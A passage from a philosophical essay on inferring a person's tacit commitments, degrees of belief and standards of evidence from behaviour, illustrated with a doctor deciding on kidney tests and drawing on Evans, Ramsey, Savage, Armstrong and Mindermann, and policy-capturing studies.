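He should let her learn from the patients' results. If he told her that itching is a poor sign of kidney disease, she could work out what that means for each kind of patient and correct her habits one at a time. Her decisions would then change for every itching patient, and he would have learned only that she can reason.

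The results may also be less tidy than the table, because she might judge new patients by how much they resemble ones she remembers. Her experience with itching diabetics would then somewhat affect how she judges anyone who itches and anyone with diabetes, even though she has no separate state for either. The investigator would have to add this possibility to his list of rivals and find a case that separates it from the other two, perhaps a patient who itches but in every other way resembles people she has always sent home.

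Evidence from forgetting is the hardest to get, because it would be unethical to damage part of a doctor's memory to see which decisions the doctor can no longer make. But researchers can alter the internals of a language model, and the philosopher Céline Budding has proposed applying Davies's test to such models.

### Objections to the causal test

Wright agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubts that it favours the compositional theory. Someone could keep the list of a hundred axioms and add a causal claim, for instance that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. That claim would predict the same patterns of learning and loss without mentioning what *a* stands for.

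I think an investigator has good evidence that a single state is behind all the doctor's decisions about itching if they change together. He needs more evidence to conclude that this state represents itching as a sign of kidney disease. She might instead be responding to scratch marks on the arms, or to how restless the patient seems, in which case the state isn't about itching. He can test these possibilities with, for example, a patient who reports itching but has no scratch marks.

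Wright also noticed that the compositional theory has twenty-one axioms, while Evans gives the speaker only twenty states. The axiom without a corresponding state says how names and predicates combine. Anyone who has all twenty dispositions already knows how to combine them, so on Evans's account this axiom has nothing left to describe, though the theory would be useless without it. Davies discussed the discrepancy in a 1987 article subtitled "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?"

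The doctor's nine states leave out whatever she does to combine a finding with a condition. If she has a distinct state for that, it should be able to fail by itself. For example, at the end of a long shift she might still react to frothy urine and to diabetes, but no longer treat the two together as worse than either alone. Without such a failure, the investigator has no reason to count a tenth state.

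Wright also complains that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans defines knowing a name by reference to knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate by reference to knowing names. Wright grants that this matches how we think about understanding words. But he wants to be able to say what a disposition is a disposition to do, and when, without relying on another disposition that relies on the first. The doctor's case largely avoids this problem, because the investigator can see how much more often she tests gout patients when they itch without first knowing what she thinks about gout.

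Wright's own suggestion starts from homing pigeons. To understand how they find their way, we could write a program that would guide a device home using what a pigeon can sense, and then find out how the bird embodies it. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon believes the program, and Wright sees no reason why each axiom of the program should correspond to exactly one state of the bird. The 1997 chapter *Tacit knowledge* argues that Wright's proposal depends on Davies's requirement rather than replacing it. This seems right to me, at least for the investigator's purposes. Different programs can pick out the same patients, and unless the parts of a program correspond to something in the doctor, the investigator has no grounds for saying that she uses one rather than another.

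Heal raises a different worry with an example. Suppose you carried a spare heart and used it to predict other people's heartbeats. You hear that a man has climbed three flights of stairs, some unconscious mechanism puts the spare heart through the same exertion, and the answer "120 beats a minute" comes to mind. The heart's size, layout and muscle would each affect a group of your predictions. If an illness changed one of these features, that group would change together and the rest would stay the same. By Davies's requirement you would have a tacit theory of hearts, even though you make the predictions only by using a heart.

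Heal was asking whether we understand other people by using a theory or by simulating them. Her example shows that a working model can pass the causal test just as a set of principles can. The doctor may have nothing in her head that amounts to the principle "itching is a sign of kidney disease". She might instead compare every patient with a vivid memory of her uncle, who had the disease and itched terribly. If she later learned that his itching was only eczema, her decisions about all itching patients might change at once. She treats itching as evidence either way, so for many purposes the difference doesn't matter, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how she reaches her decisions.

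The causal test doesn't answer Kripke either. It might show that a single state causes the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences with *F*. But that state could be knowledge that *F* means "bald", or knowledge that *F* means "bald" for the first million people and "bearded" after that, and it would pass the test either way.

### Networks with no separate beliefs

All of this assumes that a person's commitments could be separate states. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe a kind of system that, they argue, has no such states.

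We ordinarily suppose that a belief has content, that it helps to cause other beliefs and behaviour, and that it is functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose it without their other beliefs changing. For example, we can easily imagine Henry waking from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call these three features together "propositional modularity".

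Discreteness also means that one belief can affect what someone thinks or does while another has no effect. In their example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief, or both, might have led him to this conclusion, and we assume that there is a fact about which did.

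Then they built a small neural network, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each of sixteen statements as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. Ten of the statements were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". A learning algorithm adjusted the network's connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

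In older computer models of memory, each fact has its own node, so a researcher can delete one fact without affecting the rest. Network A has no separate node for "Dogs have fur". It produces every answer using many connections, each of which helps with many statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the information about dogs and fur played a part when the network answered a question about cats.

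Network B had the same training plus one more statement, "Fish have eggs". If the extra fact were stored as a separate item, the two networks should differ in one place, but they differ throughout. A researcher could train any number of other networks that also get "Dogs have fur" right, and they would have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and connections. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that helps explain their behaviour, but networks of this kind would have no such likeness.

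They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, and if the networks are a rival to older psychological theories rather than an account of how the brain carries those theories out, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work like this. Objecting that a network with sixteen facts is too simple to model human memory therefore doesn't refute their conclusion, because it disputes only the first condition.

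It is less clear that the networks have no separate states of any kind. A speaker who fits Evans's compositional theory doesn't have a separate state for each sentence either. She has one for *F* and one for *a*, and uses both to understand *Fa*. Network A answered correctly that cats have legs and that they don't have scales, though it had been trained on neither statement. In a speaker, this would be some evidence of a reusable state for cats. It is weak evidence here, because the codes overlap. The code for "have legs" shares six of its eight digits with the code for "have fleas", which the network had learned was true of cats. It may have been responding to the shared digits.

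### Clark's reply and the problem of two sufficient reasons

Some critics suggested that the networks do store each statement separately, in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence very hard to find, but someone who knew the system could erase it and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must show that one is likely. To apply the causal test, a researcher would try to make the network lose "Dogs have fur" and check whether its other answers stay the same.

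Others proposed that the belief is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives the statement. For "Dogs have fur", the values are 21, 75, 73 and 12. But this pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and hardly ever think about it. These critics could instead say that the belief is a lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the same connections underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

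Andy Clark thought that one could identify which belief caused an action without finding a separate state for that belief. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* reports his proposal that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief was a cause and the second was not, however her brain stores them.

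Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau concluded that the butler was lying because of his belief about the train, and never thought about the hotel. Without that belief, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then gives the wrong result, because the belief about the train caused the conclusion even though Clouseau would have reached it anyway. Stich points out that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion.

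Removing facts one at a time can mislead an investigator when either of two facts would be enough for the same decision. Suppose a doctor sees a diabetic with frothy urine, and either fact alone would lead her to order a test. The investigator removes the diabetes from the record, and she still orders the test. He restores the diabetes and removes the frothy urine, and she orders the test again. He would be wrong to conclude that she ignores both facts. If he removes both together and she sends the patient home, he knows that each was sufficient, but he still doesn't know which one moved her in the original case. The time she takes may help. If she normally relies on the diabetes, she should decide more slowly when it is missing, because she has to look for another reason.

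One can also reject the assumption that everyday talk about beliefs requires separate inner states, as interpretationists do. For them, if an agent behaves in the right way, no discovery about its inner workings could show that it has no beliefs. Bogdan (2015) argues that commonsense psychology is a social practice of using and sharing information about other people, and is not committed to any definite design of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that a science can fail to support our everyday categories without showing that they are empty. For example, quantum physics doesn't vindicate our belief in tables, but this doesn't prove that there are no tables.

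Stich later came to doubt eliminativism for a different reason. Even if everyday psychology is wrong about what beliefs are like, it doesn't follow that there are none. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which exist, and chemists were wrong about phlogiston, which doesn't. To know whether beliefs are more like planets or phlogiston, we would need to know how much of a theory has to be true for its words to refer to anything. If nearly all of it must be true, then hardly anything in current science exists, since most theories contain mistakes. But if a theory can be almost entirely wrong and its words still refer, then perhaps phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen.

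In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon supposed that the right answer lay somewhere between these extremes. Stich now thinks such cases have no right answer, so the claim that beliefs do not exist is probably neither true nor false. An investigator who finds that the doctor's decisions about itching all change together can report this without first deciding whether the state behind them is a belief.

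## Recovering degrees of belief from choices

An investigator can know that the doctor treats itching as a warning sign without knowing how likely she thinks an itching patient is to have kidney disease. The old way to measure someone's confidence was to offer them a bet. If the doctor will pay at most £25 for a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has the disease, her degree of belief that he has it seems to be 0.25.

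The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey thought that measuring belief by the bets a person will accept was basically sound but inexact. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he pointed out that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty, and that some people enjoy a gamble while others avoid one whatever the odds. Offering a bet may even change what someone thinks. Ramsey wanted to measure a person's values and confidence together, using only her preferences.

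### Ramsey's method

Ramsey assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by how likely the person thinks that result is. Let *p* be the doctor's degree of belief in some claim. If an option gives her something worth *b* when the claim is true and *c* when it is false, the option is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c* to her. At the start, the investigator knows none of these numbers.

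Ramsey begins with a claim that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, which he calls "ethically neutral". The agent values any two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether the claim is true. For most people, the claim that a coin will land heads is ethically neutral.

He also needs her to believe the claim to degree one half, and he can check this without asking her for a number. Suppose she would rather have a weekend by the sea than a box of chocolates. He offers her the weekend if the coin lands heads and the chocolates if it lands tails, or else the reverse. If she doesn't mind which offer she gets, then

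*p* × weekend + (1 − *p*) × chocolates = *p* × chocolates + (1 − *p*) × weekend

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows algebraically that the equation can hold only if *p* = 0.5, because the two prizes differ in value.

The investigator can now use the coin to measure how much she values other things. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so he sets the chocolates at 2 and the weekend at 10. A coin toss between them is worth 6. He finds that she would be just as happy to have dinner at a good restaurant for certain, so the dinner is also worth 6. A toss between the dinner and the chocolates is worth 4, and so is a new novel, which she finds equally attractive.

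With these values he can measure her confidence in anything else. He shows her the file of a stranger whose test result is in a sealed envelope. She can have the novel for certain, or she can have the weekend if the stranger has kidney disease and the chocolates if he doesn't. Suppose she is indifferent. If the certain prize is worth *a*, then *a* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*, and so

*p* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*) = (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25

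Ramsey required the measured degree of belief to be the same whichever prizes the investigator uses. If hers is 0.25, then a gamble that gives her the dinner if the stranger is ill and the chocolates if he isn't should be worth 3 to her, halfway between the values of the chocolates and the novel. If she values it at 5, the two sets of prizes give different answers, and the investigator shouldn't report 0.25.

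There may be no perfectly neutral claims, since even a coin toss may matter to someone who prefers heads. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new theorem in Ramsey's style that doesn't require them. A more practical worry is that a doctor may well care whether the stranger is ill.

### Savage's theorem

Ramsey only sketched the mathematics behind his method. Leonard Savage fully proved a similar result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Such results, called representation theorems, show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she had particular degrees of belief and values, and maximised expected value.

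Savage describes a choice in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be, and an act determines which outcome the person gets in each state. He can start without Ramsey's coin. If a woman would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than the same prize if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage assumes that she can divide the possibilities as finely as needed, for instance by combining the weather with a long series of coin tosses. The theorem then gives her exactly one set of probabilities, and a scale of values that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

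All this requires that an outcome be worth the same to her whatever the state of the world. If the prize is a pair of skis, she may choose to win them if it snows rather than if it rains, even though she expects rain.

In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage with a more serious example. A man loves his wife, who is about to have a dangerous operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather win money if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. On Savage's method, this preference implies that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads, but he doesn't. One could treat "money with his wife alive" and "money without her" as different outcomes, but the theorem requires him to have preferences about acts that give any outcome in any state, including an impossible act that gives him money with his wife alive in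 a state in which she has died.

The assumption also makes Savage's probabilities unique. Suppose the file belongs to one of the doctor's own patients. Her degree of belief that he is ill is 0.5, and if he were ill, she would enjoy any of the prizes only a third as much. The gamble between the weekend and the chocolates is now worth 0.5 × 10/3 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 2.67, and the novel for certain is worth 0.5 × 4/3 + 0.5 × 4 ≈ 2.67. So she is indifferent between them, as she would be if her degree of belief were 0.25 and his health made no difference to her enjoyment. The two accounts agree about every other choice among these prizes, so offering her more of these choices won't reveal which account is right.

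### The trade-off between belief and desire

The doctor's everyday decisions raise the same problem. Let *B* be the benefit, as she sees it, of testing a patient who has kidney disease, and let *C* be the cost of testing one who doesn't, in money, worry and wasted time. She orders the test when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose she can't decide about a certain patient, so the expected benefit and the expected harm are equal. She may think he has a 20% chance of having the disease and regard the benefit as four times the harm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Or she may think the chance is 50% and regard the benefit and the harm as equal, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 1.

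Watching her with other patients isn't enough to determine her degrees of belief, because her decision depends only on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the ratio of *B* to *C*. If one doctor's odds are always four times another's, and the first doctor's ratio of *B* to *C* is a quarter of the second's, they will make the same decision about every patient.

| Patient | Cautious doctor (benefit is 4 times the cost) | Alarmed doctor (benefit equals the cost) | What both do |
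|---|---|---|---|
| Young man with mild tiredness | 0.05 | 0.17 | Send him home |
| Middle-aged woman with itching | 0.2 | 0.5 | Hesitate |
| Old man with diabetes and frothy urine | 0.5 | 0.8 | Order the test |

It matters which doctor the investigator is dealing with. If one in five patients like the woman with itching has the disease, the alarmed doctor overestimates the risk, and showing her the figures might lead her to order fewer tests. The cautious doctor already has the risk right, so anyone who wants her to test fewer patients would have to persuade her that missing a case is less serious than she thinks.

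### Philosophical objections

Some philosophers doubt that we can learn about degrees of belief from representation theorems, even when outcomes have a fixed value. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda points out that the preferences in these theorems also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that people maximise expected value.

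His example uses a scale from 1 to 10. Someone whose ordinary degree of belief in a claim is 0.25 has 9 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.25 on this scale, and 7.75 for the claim's being false. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so they can't be probabilities. If she subtracts 1 from each number before using it as a weight, though, she will make the same choices as she would with ordinary degrees of belief. The doctor's gamble comes to 2.25 × 10 + 6.75 × 2 = 36, and the novel for certain comes to 9 × 4 = 36.

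This may be no more troubling than the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or the same one in different notations. The scale from 1 to 10 looks like a different notation, since we can convert every number back and lose nothing. But the cautious and alarmed doctors differ in more than notation because they expect different things. The alarmed doctor should be surprised when most of her itching patients turn out to be healthy.

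Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining degrees of belief in terms of preferences. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), they imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all things. He still has opinions about what is likely, but no preferences from which anyone could infer them. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic notion that we can't define in terms of preference. An investigator can accept this and still use choices as evidence, but shouldn't assume that a person with no relevant preferences has no degrees of belief.

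In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems fail at both purposes philosophers have used them for. The first is to say what degrees of belief and values are, and Meacham and Weisberg find every version of this either inaccurate or uninteresting. The second is to show that rational people must have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and must maximise expected value.

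Inaccuracy is a danger because people often violate the theorems' conditions. In Daniel Ellsberg's famous 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. No probabilities fit both preferences. An investigator could look for the probabilities that come closest, but would have to decide what counts as close, because Savage's theorem doesn't define it.

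As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* points out, decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about what rational belief and desire are like. The investigator can worry less about the second task. He wants to know how confident the doctor is and doesn't have to prove that she ought to be consistent, though she does need to be consistent enough for his numbers to be meaningful. Frank Ramsey himself drew back from the psychological side of his proposal. His 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, instead treats subjective probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

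### Holding the values fixed

An investigator who sets the payoffs doesn't have to guess what the doctor cares about. He might give her a stack of old files, pay her £4 for each patient she picks who has the disease, and charge her £1 for each one she picks who is healthy. If she maximises her expected winnings, she will pick a patient whenever she thinks the chance of disease is above 0.2. But she may dislike losing £1 more than she values winning the same amount, or pick extra patients because she hates to miss a case even in an old file.

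He can avoid having to know how much she values money by offering the same prize for two different bets. She can have £50 if the patient has the disease, or £50 if a card drawn from a pack of a hundred is red. He varies the number of red cards until she doesn't care which bet she gets. If that happens at 25 red cards, her degree of belief that the patient has the disease is 0.25, however much she wants £50. This still assumes that she wants it equally whether or not the patient is ill.

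It also assumes that she doesn't mind the difference between known and unknown odds, though many of Ellsberg's subjects do. The investigator can check this by repeating the exercise with a prize she wins if the patient is *healthy*. If she is indifferent at 20 red cards for "ill" and at 70 for "healthy", the numbers add up to 90 instead of 100, and neither reliably measures her confidence.

But setting payoffs changes the situation. She may think harder about a file when money is at stake than she does about a patient at the end of a long morning. A language model raises a different problem, because it has no use for £50. An investigator can tell it to maximise its score, but he also has to find out whether it adopts that aim.

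### Proper scoring rules

Another approach is to ask the doctor for a probability and pay her according to its accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the probability she reports and what happens. The rule is *proper* if she maximises her expected payment by reporting her real degree of belief, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers her expected payment.

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. She reports a number *r*, and her penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the patient has the disease and *r*² if he doesn't. Suppose her degree of belief is 0.3. If she reports it honestly, she expects a penalty of

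0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If she reports either 0.5 or 0.1 instead, she expects a penalty of 0.25. In general the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* = *p*.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between her report and the truth, which is 1 − *r* if he has the disease and *r* if he doesn't. An honest report of 0.3 would have an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A report of 0 would have an expected penalty of 0.3, so she does better under this rule by claiming to be certain that he is healthy.

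Even Brier's rule gives her little reason to be precise. If she reports 0.4 when she believes 0.3, her expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.22, an increase hardly worth the effort of avoiding. And the rule works only if she wants to minimise the expected penalty. If the investigator turns the penalty into money and she dislikes risk, she will tend to shade her report towards 0.5, where the penalty is the same whatever happens.

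A scoring rule doesn't solve Aumann's problem either. The doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that her patient is ill, and she would care about money only a third as much if he were. She minimises her expected loss of utility from the penalty by reporting 0.25, the same figure that Ramsey's method gave.

Scoring rules reward people for reporting their degrees of belief honestly, but honesty helps less when the commitments are tacit. The doctor who says that she just gets a feel for it may honestly report a number that has little to do with how she picks patients. The investigator has to compare her stated belief with her decisions before he can treat it as the belief behind them.

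### Using several decisions

If we can't infer the doctor's beliefs or values from one decision, it's natural to look at several decisions about the same patient. Besides ordering the test, the doctor might change the patient's tablets, refer him to a specialist or ask him to come back in a month. All these decisions should reflect the same degree of belief that he has kidney disease.

But each decision has its own benefits and burdens. Suppose the investigator finds the points at which she is indifferent about the test and about the referral. He then has two equations but three unknowns, which are her degree of belief and the ratio of benefit to burden for each decision. A third decision adds another equation but also another ratio, so he always has one more unknown than equations unless he knows something about how the ratios are related. For example, he might know that a specialist's appointment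 is four times as much trouble for the patient as a blood test and has the same benefit.

The investigator can get further by asking which of two possibilities the doctor thinks is more likely, rather than trying to put a number on her belief. Say the laboratory can process only one more sample today, and she has to choose between two patients. If she thinks that finding the disease would do each of them the same good, and that an unnecessary test would do each the same harm, she will choose the one she thinks is more likely to have it. The investigator learns whom she considers at greater risk without knowing how she weighs benefits against harms. If one patient is thirty and the other is ninety, though, she may choose the younger one because she thinks there is more to gain from treating that patient.

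Observing several decisions can also show that no single degree of belief fits them all. Suppose the doctor accepts one bet on a patient's illness that is worthwhile only if her degree of belief is above 0.6, and turns down another that is worthwhile if it is above 0.3. Then either she doesn't value the payoffs as the investigator supposed, or she isn't acting on one degree of belief. Researchers have developed tests of this kind for language models, and these tests don't require knowing the model's values.

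### Telling aims from errors

The reasoning so far assumes that the doctor chooses what she thinks is best, but she may be tired, biased or bad at weighing risks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone who may be irrational in unknown ways. They are concerned with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by watching what they do.

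One model describes a person by a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives the value she places on each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows what she would do in every situation, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from that.

An observer can't work out both what someone wants and how she plans from her behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. A doctor who orders tests may therefore care about nothing and order them by blind routine. She may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does at each moment. Or she may hate everything she does and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

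Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't justify our preference for a less peculiar account by its simplicity. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits the doctor must yield her behaviour when we apply its planner to its reward function, and that step takes hardly any extra code. So no account can be much simpler than a plain description of her behaviour. Each of the peculiar accounts adds only a few lines to such a description, so they are among the simplest accounts available.

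A sensible account of the doctor's behaviour also has an opposite that is about equally simple. It reverses both everything she wants and how her planner responds to wants, so her behaviour stays the same. Under this opposite account, she tries to miss kidney disease and systematically fails, rather than trying to find it and mostly succeeding.

These results are restricted to what they call reasonable programming languages, because one could always invent a language in which the sensible account has a very short name. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the peculiar ones, because it would have to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full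 account would have to give the size of every such effect.

The peculiar accounts are less of a threat in practice than this suggests. A real investigator has seen the doctor make only a few hundred decisions, so he doesn't know what she would do in every situation. Saying that she wants only to do whatever she does doesn't help him predict what she will do with the next patient, but saying that she is trying to find kidney disease does. The opposite account is harder to dismiss because it makes the same predictions as the sensible one. He rejects it because he knows what doctors are usually like.

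Mistaken beliefs can also hide more ordinary aims. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they show their cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The two accounts give her opposite aims and opposite beliefs, and both explain why she called.

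If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this helps only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. If Alice is human, we could observe what she does when she already knows Bob's hand. But Armstrong and Mindermann think we rely on assumptions about people even then, and would not get far without them.

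*Normative assumptions* are assumptions about which aims people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. A common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If a doctor always forgets to consider kidney disease in men under forty, an observer who assumes random mistakes will conclude that she thinks young men are safe from it, or that she doesn't care about them.

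For the doctor, the most useful assumption may be that her confidence is roughly accurate. The investigator could check how many of the patients she hesitates over turn out to have the disease. If one in five do, and her degrees of belief match the real frequencies, then she is the cautious doctor, with a degree of belief of 0.2 and a benefit four times the cost. But this assumes that she judges the risk correctly, and whether she does may be what he wanted to find out. He could also ask her about the same patients under Brier's rule. If she reports about 0.2, two methods that could go wrong in different ways have given the same answer. If she reports 0.5, she may be the alarmed doctor, or she may be picking patients based on something that her reported number leaves out.

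## Recovering a person's standards of evidence and comparing them with what the person says

Two doctors may both put a man's chance of kidney disease at 20%, one because of his blood pressure and the other because his brother had the disease. An investigator can't tell from the number alone what either doctor counts as evidence. To find out, the investigator has to change the facts in the file and see how each doctor's estimate changes.

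### How policy capturing works

In policy capturing, the investigator chooses the cues, which are the pieces of information a judge might use. He writes imaginary cases in which the cues vary, collects the judge's verdict on each, and estimates from the verdicts how much weight she gives each cue. He also presents some cases twice to see how consistent her verdicts are. He then uses the weights to predict her verdicts on new cases.

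Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, gave 36 GPs in Cornwall 100 imaginary patients on a computer. Each patient was described by twelve cues, such as cholesterol level, age, weight and drinking habits. The doctors marked their likelihood of prescribing a cholesterol-lowering drug on a bar running from "very low" to "very high". The first thirty patients then appeared again under new numbers. If a doctor marks the same patient low the first time and high the second, some of the equation's errors in predicting her marks are due to her own inconsistency.

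Testing the equation on new cases shows whether it can predict verdicts other than those it was fitted to. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had students judge possible room-mates, estimated each student's weights from 70 cases, and tested the weights on another 30.

### Eight patients and three cues

Suppose the doctor's files contain only three facts, each either present (1) or absent (0). *T* is a positive urine test, *R* is the patient's report of symptoms, and *S* is a specialist's opinion that something is wrong with the kidneys. There are eight possible combinations, and for each one the doctor rates how strongly she suspects kidney disease, from 0 to 100.

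| Test (*T*) | Patient's report (*R*) | Specialist (*S*) | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The ratings follow the rule 20 + 40*T* + 5*R* + 25*S*, but the investigator doesn't know that yet. To find the weight of the test, he compares the patients who have a positive test with those who don't:

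(60 + 65 + 85 + 90) / 4 − (20 + 25 + 45 + 50) / 4 = 75 − 35 = 40

He does the same for the patient's report (57.5 − 52.5 = 5) and the specialist's opinion (67.5 − 42.5 = 25). The starting point is 20, the value for the patient with none of the three.

This works because the cases are balanced. Two of the four patients with a positive test report symptoms, and so do two of the four with a negative test, so their reports raise both averages by the same amount and cancel when he subtracts. In real studies, some cues vary by degree and people's ratings are inconsistent, so investigators use multiple regression, which finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

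Now suppose the specialist is worried about every patient who reports symptoms and about nobody else. *R* and *S* then always occur together, and only four of the eight patients remain, with ratings of 20, 50, 60 and 90. Those with both cues average 70 and those with neither average 40, so the two cues together add 30 to the rating. The investigator cannot divide the 30 between them, because weights of 5 and 25, 25 and 5, or 15 and 15 all fit perfectly.

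To find out how much the report is worth, he needs the doctor's rating of a patient who reports symptoms but doesn't worry the specialist. The doctor will rate that patient 25 if the report is worth 5, and 45 if it is worth 25. Even a thousand more ratings of the four kinds of patient he already has wouldn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Cues that only tend to occur together cause a milder version of the problem, because different measures of a cue's importance start to disagree. One measure is how much worse the equation fits without the cue. Among the four patients, this is zero for both the report and the specialist's opinion, because the equation fits just as well with only one of the two. Another measure is the share of the variation in her ratings that is associated with the cue, which is 36% for each. Harries explains that such measures become equivalent only when the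 cues are uncorrelated. Many investigators therefore invent cases with uncorrelated cues, and accept that some of the patients will look odd to a doctor.

### Hoffman's warning

The equation predicts the doctor's ratings exactly, but she may not be adding. She could start at 90, her rating for the sickest patient, and subtract 40 if the test is negative, 25 if the specialist is unconcerned and 5 if the patient has no complaints. Or she might remember one past patient of each of the eight kinds and repeat the rating she gave that patient. All three methods would produce the same table.

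In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called equations of this kind "paramorphic". Harries explains that such an equation captures the general shape of a judge's policy, but the policy may take quite a different form in the judge's mind. The causal test could show whether the doctor is adding up cues or remembering patients.

Averages can also hide the way cues combine. A second doctor might listen to the specialist only when the test is positive. She starts at 20, adds 5 for the patient's report and 15 for a positive test, and adds another 50 if the test is positive and the specialist is worried. Her differences of means also come to 40, 5 and 25. But if the specialist is worried about a patient who has no other warning signs, the first doctor's rating is 45 and the second's is 20. An investigator who publishes only the weights would describe both doctors the same way.

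Captured policies usually contain few cues. In Harries's studies, an average of four out of twelve or thirteen cues influenced a doctor's judgments. She also cites a 1976 study by Roose and Doherty in which people choosing salesmen used between six and nine of the 64 available cues. Harries counts a cue as used only when its weight is statistically distinguishable from zero, so some of the other cues may have had a small effect.

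If the verdict is a decision, its weights reflect both what a doctor counts as evidence and what she wants. Harries later asked her Cornish GPs to judge the risk of heart disease in the same 100 patients. They agreed more about risk than about prescribing. They prescribed only for patients they considered at high risk, but some withheld the drug when such a patient smoked. In an earlier study, doctors had explained that they might refuse the drug to persuade a smoker to quit. An investigator who saw only the prescriptions could have wrongly concluded that the GPs who withheld the drug thought smoking lowered the risk of heart disease.

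### Standards that show in an inquiry

In policy capturing, someone else decides what information the person gets. In ordinary life people choose what to find out and when to stop looking, and those choices depend on standards that a list of weights leaves out. For example, one doctor may stop looking once she has a diagnosis that fits, while another keeps going until she has ruled out the alternatives.

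Sandoval (2005), in *Understanding students' practical epistemologies and their influence on learning through inquiry*, distinguishes students' ideas about formal science, the kind that professionals do, from what he calls their practical epistemologies, the ideas about knowledge that guide their own investigations. He argues that research on students' ideas about formal science is unlikely to reveal how they see their own efforts. For example, a pupil might say that scientists must repeat their experiments, then do her own experiment once and write down the answer.

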